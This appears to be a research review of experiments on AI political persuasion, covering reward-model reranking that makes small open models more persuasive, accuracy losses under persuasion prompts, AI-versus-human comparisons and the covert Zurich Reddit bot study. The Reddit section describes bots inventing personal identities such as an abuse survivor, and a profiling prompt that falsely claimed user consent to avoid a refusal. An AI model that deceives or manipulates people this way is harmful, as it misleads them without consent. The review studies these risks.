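A regulator that repeats a developer's trial learns how persuasive one model is under one set of instructions. The result may be very different if someone retrains the model or tells it to argue differently. The largest experiment on what makes a model persuasive comes from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the effects of a model's size, its training, its instructions and the information it has about the person it is talking to.

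### The design

The participants were British adults from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a written conversation with a model that tried to persuade them. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 19 models and 707 statements on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and tax. The study reports 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so there were only 42,357 individuals. Because the researchers randomly varied the model, its instructions, its extra training and its access to personal information, they could estimate the effect of each separately.

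| What changed | Gain (pp) | Effect without the change (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |

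### Model size

The researchers measured size by training compute, the number of computing operations used in a model's initial training. Their cleanest test used open models, which anyone can download and modify. The smallest had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the largest had 405 billion. All of them received the same further training on 100,000 ordinary conversations, so differences in that training could not explain the results. Among these models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points. Across all models, including commercial ones, the figure was 1.59:

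gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new compute ÷ old compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute would add about 1.6 points, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2.

Among commercial models alone, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted people's views by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5, which probably used over five times as much compute, shifted them by 10.5 points, and Grok-3, with perhaps twelve times as much compute as GPT-4o, shifted them by 9.1.

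The effects of size and post-training are hard to separate in commercial models because developers change both at once and disclose little about either. Suppose a company trains a model with ten times the compute and also teaches it to give short, cautious answers. The extra compute might add 1.6 points and the change in answers might remove 2, so an outsider would see a larger model that persuades less. The compute figures for these models are also outsiders' estimates.

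The best comparison is between two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believe were the same size. The March 2025 version beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. According to the formula, achieving that gain through size alone would require about 160 times as much compute. OpenAI was presumably trying to make a better assistant, not a more persuasive one, so a routine update can substantially increase persuasiveness as a side effect. A developer that tested only the August version would have missed the increase.

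### Why earlier studies found less benefit from size

Two studies from 2024 tested single written messages from models that are now old. Anthropic compared generations of Claude and found that newer models wrote more persuasive arguments. But each generation differed from the last in training as well as size, so the comparison could not show which mattered. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested messages from 24 models on 25,982 people and found sharply diminishing returns to model size. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, and beyond that point extra size added little.

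In a conversation, a model has to follow what someone says, answer objections it could not have predicted and produce new evidence each time, which gives a more capable model more chances to do better. The 2025 study also found that conversations with GPT-4o were 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and that the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent. This doesn't prove that the back-and-forth itself persuades people, because the conversations may also have contained more material. Comparing them with static texts of the same length would help to settle that.

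The effects of conversation also lasted longer than in OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's voice, where they had almost disappeared after a week. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the British study retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. It added only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

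The second used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how far a participant's opinion would move, using 56,283 conversations for which they knew the actual change. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. If a participant objected that a higher minimum wage would close small shops, for example, one draft might sympathise with shopkeepers and another might cite employment figures.

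Choosing among a model's drafts added 2.32 points for open models. The smallest of them, Llama-3.1-8B, can run on a laptop. According to the study's 2025 preprint, its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". This is a little misleading, because fine-tuning the small model to imitate good conversations did almost nothing. The gain came from using a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, to choose among the small model's drafts. Someone who didn't want to depend on OpenAI would need an open model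 to choose the drafts, and the researchers did not test one.

The method is cheap for a government or a well-funded campaign, but less so for an individual. Paying people £12 an hour for 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000. Once someone has trained a reward model, though, others could copy it at almost no cost. The same concern is one reason a later study withheld most of its transcripts.

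A smaller experiment suggests that imitation can work. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) also used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it on conspiracy texts, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasively, and then on persuasive arguments that Anthropic had collected. The second step increased attitude change by a modest 0.3 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments produced no additional gain. This is nearly the reverse of the British result, but the 835 participants read static texts, and texts by GPT-4 did no better than neutral ones. The best training method probably depends on the data and on whether the model writes messages or holds conversations.

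### Instructions and personal information

The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, and was 27 per cent more effective than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins with a lot of listening, have both interested political scientists, but they did worse than the simple instruction. Either might still work well when a human uses it, since people may doubt that a chatbot cares what they think.

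Personalisation had surprisingly little effect, given that OpenAI put "individualized persuasion" at the top of its list of risks in 2023. The researchers tried adding personal details, such as the participant's age, education, party and reasons for her opinion, to the instructions, using them in fine-tuning and giving them to the reward model. No method added more than one point. Dalmiere and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81 per cent, but that figure compares GPT-4 with personal information to human persuaders without it, so it combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of using a model instead of a person.

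The British experiment measured only how much a profile adds to the tailoring a model can already do from the conversation. If a participant mentions that she runs a café, for example, any competent model can talk about cafés, even without her profile. The result therefore does not show that tailoring is useless. It is also weak evidence about a chatbot with access to a year of someone's messages and information about what frightens them.

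### The number of checkable claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the successful methods worked mainly by putting more information into the conversation. They used GPT-4o to count fact-checkable claims, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. "Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015" would count as a claim, while "workers deserve respect" would not. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in effects between all the experimental conditions, and 75 per cent among commercial models.

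This is suggestive, but the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence might also make a model sound more confident or write more. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to a direct test by making models write as briefly and slowly as people do. Claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. That is about 0.17 points per claim, so the later claims in a long conversation may add less than the first few. But this test also changed length and speed. In research on conspiracy beliefs, *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that people who changed their minds mostly credited the AI's tailored facts and reasoning.

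The main evidence against the theory comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), in which Chen, Kalla and Le gave the same information instruction to seven newer models, with 19,145 participants, and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it nearly halved the effect of GPT-5. GPT-5 increased the share of people who took its side by 20 percentage points with a plain instruction to persuade, but by only 11 with the information instruction. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Opinions shifted much more in conversations where the model urged people to act, for instance by calling a politician, although a model may be more likely to suggest this to someone who already agrees.

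Chen and colleagues tested only two policies, and they had a model rate how prominent the evidence was instead of counting claims. Their results don't overturn a pattern found across 707 statements, but they make it unsafe to assume that one instruction brings out the most persuasive behaviour in every model.

Even if it is the claims that persuade people, it is unclear whether they are being persuaded rationally. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three explanations. Each claim might add some weight to the case, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without considering the claims themselves. The first two are compatible with careful reasoning. The third looks more like manipulation, because it would work just as well with bad evidence.

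### The loss of accuracy

Much of the evidence was in fact bad. A model with web access checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate, but the methods that increased persuasion generally reduced accuracy:

| Change | Persuasion (pp) | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | down 2 points |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025 | +3.5 | down 13 points |
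| Imitation of persuasive conversations | no clear change | up 5 points |

Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its accuracy from 78 to 62 per cent. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that this happens because models run out of reliable facts and turn to less reliable claims.

False claims do not seem to persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, however, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also found that, after accounting for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive.

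Whether false claims caused the persuasion or only accompanied it may matter little to the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the best model, instruction, training and personalisation would produce a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained about 22 claims each, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate, so a listener would hear roughly seven inaccurate claims in a few minutes, compared with about one in an average conversation in the study. The listener would probably not notice, since participants in the 2026 experiments were almost no more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation does not require intent, so a developer could produce a model that meets it just by optimising for persuasion.

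### Newer models

In the 2026 experiments, six models, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted attitudes by about 13 points on average. This is more than the 10.6 points for frontier models in the 2025 study. But the newer study covered only ten policies that debaters had picked as easy to argue for, and every model used the information instruction. Models have probably become more persuasive, though the two studies can't show by how much.

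Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 1,500 people, using 60 statements from the British study on which people were more persuadable. Support rose by 12.6 points, but there was no control group whose change could be subtracted. Labeling the chatbot as an AI made no difference, but showing people its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal, cut the shift to 6.3 points. Disclosing the instructions therefore seems to weaken AI persuasion without eliminating it, which fits the view that influence can work even when the target is aware of it.

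All these results come from paid volunteers who agreed to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which an AI tried to work arguments for a universal basic income into conversations about other things. A single open conversation about basic income in a survey had ten times the effect of eight weeks of these attempts. Effects also fade. In the 2026 experiments, a 12.9-point shift had shrunk to 1.9 points when researchers contacted people again five to ten months later.

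### What a test of the released model can miss

A test before release can come fairly close to measuring the full persuasive ability of a commercial model that people can use only through its developer's service. The reward model added less than a point to the persuasiveness of such models, so the choice of instructions matters more. Google DeepMind's testers told Gemini 3 Pro to use techniques such as appeals to fear and guilt. If plain facts persuade better, such a test may understate the model's ability. Developers should try several instructions, including one that asks only for evidence, and repeat the test after major updates.

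The problem is harder with open models, because the developer can't control what others do after release. A test of Llama-3.1-8B as Meta released it would have missed about a third of the persuasive effect the model later achieved with a reward model. The developer could run the test with a reward model, but someone else might later find a better method.

Rules based on size also don't cover Llama-3.1-8B. Training it took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirteenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The refusals and monitoring that OpenAI relies on would not help much either, since a propagandist can run the model on their own computer.

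The same finding gives developers an argument for doing less about manipulation. If a free model persuades as well as a new commercial one, Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to count that in favour of a release. A company could also argue that manipulation is not a systemic risk under EU law, which requires such a risk to be specific to the most advanced models. But the small model matched a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and both arguments depend on whether it could also match the frontier models of 2026, which is an open question.

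## AI against debaters, canvassers and other human persuaders

A shift of 10 or 13 points on an attitude scale is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, published in June 2026 and revised in November. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 written conversations with an AI or a human. The researchers registered their methods and main analyses before collecting the data.

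### Who the human persuaders were

The first three experiments concerned ten British policy questions. As in the British study of 2025, participants rated their agreement before and after a conversation. In these experiments, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group talked to an AI about something non-political.

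| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Prolific users, with no selection for skill | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Prolific users who had won through a four-round persuasion tournament, which served as their practice | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | World championship debaters, who chose the issues, researched them and held about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
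| 19 professional canvassers | Canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, who saw the issues a week in advance | 5.9 |

The experts had a financial incentive to persuade people, with canvassers earning £140 an hour and bonuses of £1,000 available. Even so, the canvassers shifted people's views by 6.9 points relative to the control group, about half the AI's effect. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the human groups.

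Expertise made little difference. World-class debaters beat random members of the public by less than four points, and the canvassers did no better than the tournament winners. Canvassers' experience may count for less in writing, where the other person can't see or hear them. The interface may also have limited the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, which also prevented persuaders from pasting in prepared answers, as people who send campaign texts for a living normally can. Human persuaders also could not start typing until the other person had replied.

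The researchers estimated that individuals within each group also differed little, and none outperformed the AI. But the debaters held only about 18 conversations each, which is few for identifying one exceptional person among 56.

### What happened when the AI slowed down

For the second experiment, 43 debaters received coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results, and see what the AI would have written at important moments. Compared only with AI conversations in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it. Coaching may have narrowed the gap, but the second experiment had no uncoached debaters for comparison.

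The researchers also restricted the AI. Normally it replied almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The restricted version had to wait about as long and write about as little as a debater. Since the models obeyed word limits only loosely, the researchers reset the limit each day:

new limit = (target average − share of sample collected × AI's average so far) ÷ share still to collect

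Suppose the target was 51 words and the AI had averaged 60 over the first 40 per cent of the sample. The next limit would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words, to bring the average for the whole sample to 51.

When limited to human speed and length, the AI lost 4.2 points, which put it level with the coached debaters. It would probably still have beaten random laypeople by about 4 points, since its original lead over them was 8.2, but this estimate is rough because it combines results from different experiments. Speed and length seem to account for most of the AI's lead over experts and about half of its lead over everyone else.

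Longer messages may be more persuasive because they contain more checkable claims, as the British study suggested. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments about 12 points weaker, and their sense of having learned something fell by the same amount, while their sense of being understood fell by only 7 points. Across 13 sets of conversations, some with people and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no remaining difference between human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the total number of claims.

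The same relationship held among people, which is better evidence for the theory than a pattern among AI models alone, but it is still a correlation. The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation, that people lost because they chose the wrong approach. In 71 per cent of human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI beat them by 6.0 points.

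### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can agree with a policy in a survey without giving anything up. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a canvassing firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had told to explain concretely what individual donations achieve. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

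The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p relative to the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3p. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The AI's lead of 14.7p is more certain. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave about 13p more on average.

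Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, and higher on all seven techniques the researchers thought might encourage giving. Such uniform ratings are hard to take at face value, because people who had just decided to give may have thought well of whoever convinced them.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the study substantially overstates this result, since people may treat fractions of a pound differently from real donations. The firm's past donors had given an average of about £36.50 each of their own money. The objection is a good reason not to expect an AI to triple a charity's income. It does less to weaken the comparison between the AI and the canvassers, because the canvassers were asking for the same small sums, although a professional's skill may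 matter most when the sum is large enough to make someone hesitate.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies a second time, most of them about ten months after their conversation. The table compares the initial and later effects for the same conversations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the later figures.

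| Persuader | Effect immediately afterwards (pp) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| People | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

The AI's effect shrank to about a seventh of its original size, and the human effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable influence on how much they gave that time.

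Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants being polite to the researchers. They had also wondered whether the AI's rapid messages left people too little time to think of objections. Opinions formed that way tend to fade faster, but the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. The lasting effect still needs confirmation, because they did not preregister this follow-up and the estimated range for the AI's effect extends close to zero.

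How much it matters that the effect fades depends on the persuader's goal. A campaign that talks to voters in the last week before an election needs the effect to last a few days, and the earlier British study found that more than a third of it remained after a month. Someone trying to change a country's outlook permanently would have to persuade people repeatedly, and none of these experiments shows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

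### From parity to a lead

Earlier research had found AI and people about equally persuasive on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It estimated a Hedges' g of 0.02 in the AI's favour, which is well within the range of chance. Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread. On an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, a g of 0.02 would be half a point.

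The individual studies disagreed a good deal, however. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single written messages, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The most recent model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the researchers considered model, format and topic together, conversations ranked well above single messages. But this analysis fitted five factors to only 12 results, and it also ranked the GPT-3 family above GPT-4, which is a reason to distrust it. Tadepalli (2026) says in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that model, format and topic explain most of the variation, but Hölbling and colleagues warn that their analysis may have overfitted the data.

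A common complaint about such comparisons is that the human persuaders had no reason to make an effort. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by paying human persuaders more when a quiz-taker chose the answer the persuader was pushing. The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each, and quiz-takers earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with them and pushed the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others.

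Quiz-takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 per cent of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9 per cent of the time. These rates include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure. The difference was largest for wrong answers, which people chose 45.7 per cent of the time with Claude and 35.4 per cent with a human. Claude's influence declined during the quiz, but the human persuaders' influence did not. This is weak evidence against assuming that an AI's influence must grow with repetition, at least when it misleads people about half the time.

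Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction. The 2026 study doesn't support that explanation, since its models used fewer emphatic words than people did, and adjusting for this did not reduce the models' lead. But the tasks differ in that a confident tone may sway someone choosing between two answers to a trivia question, while a policy debate leaves more room for evidence.

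GPT-4 also did well in a study of online debates published in 2025. According to Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating*, some of the debaters, both human and AI, received details such as their opponent's age, ethnicity, job and political affiliation. Digital Watch's *AI outperforms humans in debate persuasiveness* reports that when GPT-4 could use such details, it changed opinions more effectively than people in 64 per cent of cases. That is a clear but not overwhelming lead, since two equally good persuaders would each score 50 per cent.

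The 2026 experiments found a larger and more consistent AI advantage, against much stronger human persuaders. Newer models are one possible reason, but the format had also changed. The AI wrote in live conversations with no length limit, using instructions already known to work, while nearly half the comparisons in the meta-analysis used texts of under 200 words. The earlier parity is consistent with the finding that a 2026 model loses most of its advantage over experts when it has to write as little as they do.

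### An audience that has agreed to listen

Tadepalli calls laboratory experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have volunteered their attention, and people willing to take part may not hold their views very firmly. A canvasser has to get someone's attention at the door before making an argument. Simon likewise considers persuasiveness easy compared with getting attention.

This criticism applies more to the size of the effects than to the AI's lead, because the human persuaders had the same willing audience. But the experiments left out a part of the job that people may do better than AI, which is getting a stranger to stop and talk for 14 minutes, because the researchers had paid the participants to be there.

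Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better than the people they tested, and that people might be more persuasive in speech or face to face than in text. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants. A woman may need only one sentence to persuade her father to see a doctor, because he trusts her, and nothing in these experiments suggests that 300 words from an AI would work as well.

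### Where the results fall on OpenAI's old scale

When OpenAI was still rating models on its four levels of persuasion risk, it had little evidence from conversations with people. The newer experiments allow a better attempt at such a rating.

Current models clearly meet OpenAI's medium definition. One of OpenAI's examples was a conversation with "a typical randomly-assigned individual", which closely matches the random laypeople in the 2026 study, whom the AI beat by 8.2 points. These experiments did not include OpenAI's other example, an op-ed from a reputable newspaper, but GPT-4o had already roughly matched professional articles in 2024.

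The evidence does not meet the critical definition, which requires a model to convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interest. More than half of the people who opposed a policy still did not support it after talking to an AI. In the quiz, where a wrong answer cost people money, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got them to choose a wrong answer less than half the time. A model that cannot persuade most opponents of a policy to support it is unlikely to convince "almost anyone" to betray an employer or give away their savings. The experiments ended in May 2026, and newer models may be more persuasive, but they would have to be far more persuasive to meet the definition.

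There is not enough evidence to decide whether current models meet the high definition. It requires effectiveness "empirically comparable" to that of a "country-wide change agent", and nobody has run such a comparison. If the phrase refers to skill in an anonymous text conversation, current models may well qualify. They beat champion debaters, and expertise added so little that a famous campaigner writing under a false name might not do much better. The phrase may also cover a national figure's following and reputation, which these experiments did not test.

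Linch prefers the broader definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships, capturing attention and changing what a whole society takes for granted. Linch therefore places current AI between the median person and the median professional, giving more weight to AI's apparently modest influence in the world than to the experiments. Someone who cares mainly about written conversations could use the same evidence to place AI above the professionals.

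OpenAI also assumed in its scale that superhuman persuasion would be close to irresistible, since it described the critical level as a "superhuman persuasive threat". The 2026 models outperformed every group of people they faced without being anywhere near irresistible. This was possible because even very good human persuaders move a stranger's opinion only a little. Whether OpenAI could have released such a model under its 2023 rules would have depended on what it meant by a country-wide change agent.

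## The covert Reddit experiment by University of Zurich researchers

The debaters and canvassers in the 2026 experiments tried to persuade people who had agreed to take part in research. People who come across an argument in ordinary life may react differently. A team linked to the University of Zurich tried to avoid this problem by not telling the people it studied. From November 2024 to March 2025, it posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum whose old posts OpenAI had used to test its models.

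### How the accounts worked

On r/ChangeMyView, every direct reply must challenge some part of the original post, and a poster who reconsiders awards the reply a delta. The rules forbid AI-generated comments.

Sources differ on the experiment's size. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports that the researchers named 13 accounts. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, which the forum's moderators later released. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a total of 1,783 comments.

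According to the team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, software discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) saw only the post. For personalised replies, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. For community-aligned replies, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

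The models drafted 16 replies to each post. Another model compared the replies in pairs and eliminated one each time until a single reply remained. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

The profiling model's instructions appear in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The instructions falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The researchers presumably wrote this so that the model would not refuse.

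Many comments also contained invented identities. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the archived comments and found that 42.9 per cent claimed some identity or experience. All of these claims were invented, though many were mundane, such as "I work in tech".

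### What the draft claimed

The researchers calculated the share of each kind of reply that earned a delta and compared it with the share for direct replies by people. They also ranked the AI's rates against those of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The "experts" were users in this group who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

| Kind of reply | Earned a delta (95% confidence interval) | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
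|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% (13–25) | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 17% (12–23) | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned | 9% (5–14) | 88th | 75th |
| Human baseline | 3% (2–3) | – | – |

The researchers assigned posts at random, so the comparison between the three kinds of AI reply is fairly sound. Knowing the poster's traits added about one point, which could easily be chance, so the most intrusive part of the experiment had no detectable benefit. This fits the small effect of personalisation in the British study. Training a model to imitate successful comments seems to have made it less persuasive.

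The comparison with people is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI repliers. The human baseline includes hasty remarks by casual visitors, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16 candidates. The AI also replied early, though the draft paper reports that adjusting for timing did not change the result. Ranking the AI against experts partly addresses the problem of casual visitors.

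Missing data is a more serious problem. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped every post that later disappeared, which left 478. If unmoved or annoyed posters deleted their posts more often than grateful ones did, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. Assuming three groups of equal size, the table implies about 70 deltas on those posts. Even if none of the missing posts would have produced a delta, the rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6 per cent, more than twice the human baseline. The AI therefore seems likely to have had some advantage, but a sixfold one is doubtful.

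It is also unclear what the deltas measured. A poster can award one for a small concession, or out of courtesy to someone who says he survived abuse, and the researchers did not check whether anyone's opinion had changed a week later. The results also cannot separate the effect of a good argument from that of a false life story. The archive doesn't record which kind of reply each comment was, so outsiders cannot check whether invented identities earned more deltas. Forum members pointed out that some of the posters may also have been bots.

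The draft describes the personalised result as approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI. That is a large claim for a method that earned no delta in more than four out of five attempts. The draft's percentiles are also not comparable with OpenAI's, because the Zurich team calculated how many individual users had a lower success rate than the AI, while OpenAI used head-to-head ratings.

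### From approval to withdrawal

The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the project in April 2024. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that this was the only one of four proposed studies to use AI bots. The committee called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university later stressed that such advice is not legally binding. The draft says the committee approved the study but does not mention the recommendations.

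The design changed after the committee approved it. According to ZME Science's *University of Zurich researchers secretly deployed AI bots on Reddit*, the approved plan did not include personalisation. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher left in September 2024, before the experiment started, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers.

On 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, the researchers wrote to the forum's moderators, who complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's reply. The university had formally warned the principal investigator but said it had no power to block publication. It also said that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate, because the study offered important insights and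 risks such as trauma were "minimal".

The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. The university then announced that the researchers had decided not to publish and that it would investigate how the project had come about. The researchers, who had at first defended their work, issued a "full and deeply felt apology".

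### The ethical argument

The basic objection to the experiment is that researchers need people's consent before intervening in their lives. The Zurich team replied that it had chosen "an ethical scenario", because people on this forum ask for arguments against their own views. But users were inviting other people to debate them, under rules that exclude AI, and had not agreed to be research subjects.

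*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions under which an American ethics board may waive consent. The research must pose no more than minimal risk, must not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare, and could not practicably be done without the waiver. Where appropriate, the researchers must also inform participants afterwards. These rules did not govern the Swiss project, but most of the dispute is about whether it met similar conditions.

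The researchers defended the experiment as minimal risk, pointing out that one of them had reviewed every comment and that none advocated a harmful position. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, answered that manipulating people by deception and without consent is not low risk. For example, a woman who was abused as a child might write about it to an account that claims a similar past, then learn months later that she had been confiding in software. Such cases were probably rare, but the researchers had no contact with the users and would have struggled to notice one. Reviewing the comments could not prevent this kind of harm, because it depended on who read them. The review also means that a researcher saw and approved each comment that used an invented identity.

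The profiling used public posts, but a person who mentions a church in one thread and a pay rise in another has not agreed to let someone combine those details to estimate their ethnicity and politics. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the reports pointed to possible violations of the law. She had not opened a formal investigation and first needed to establish whether the university or individuals were responsible.

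The researchers argued that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. Labelling each comment would have defeated the study's purpose, but that justifies only silence about AI. The accounts also posted lies that the study didn't need, since the researchers could have instructed the models never to claim a personal history. Swissinfo cites the psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who accept that misinformation research sometimes has to conceal its exact purpose but say people should still know from the outset that they are taking part in a study.

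The researchers could also have asked the moderators for permission, since the moderators had supported earlier studies of the forum. The moderators would have declined, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. A refusal would have been a reason to change the design or run the study elsewhere, but it wouldn't have shown that seeking permission was impracticable.

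The team disclosed the experiment afterwards, as planned, by writing to the moderators. The moderators' public post could reach only people who still read the forum. A user who had awarded a delta in December and then left might never learn that the story that changed her mind was false. Sen and colleagues note that debriefing has practical limits in large or anonymous online studies. These limits count against running deceptive studies in such settings, at least when the deception concerns something as serious as rape.

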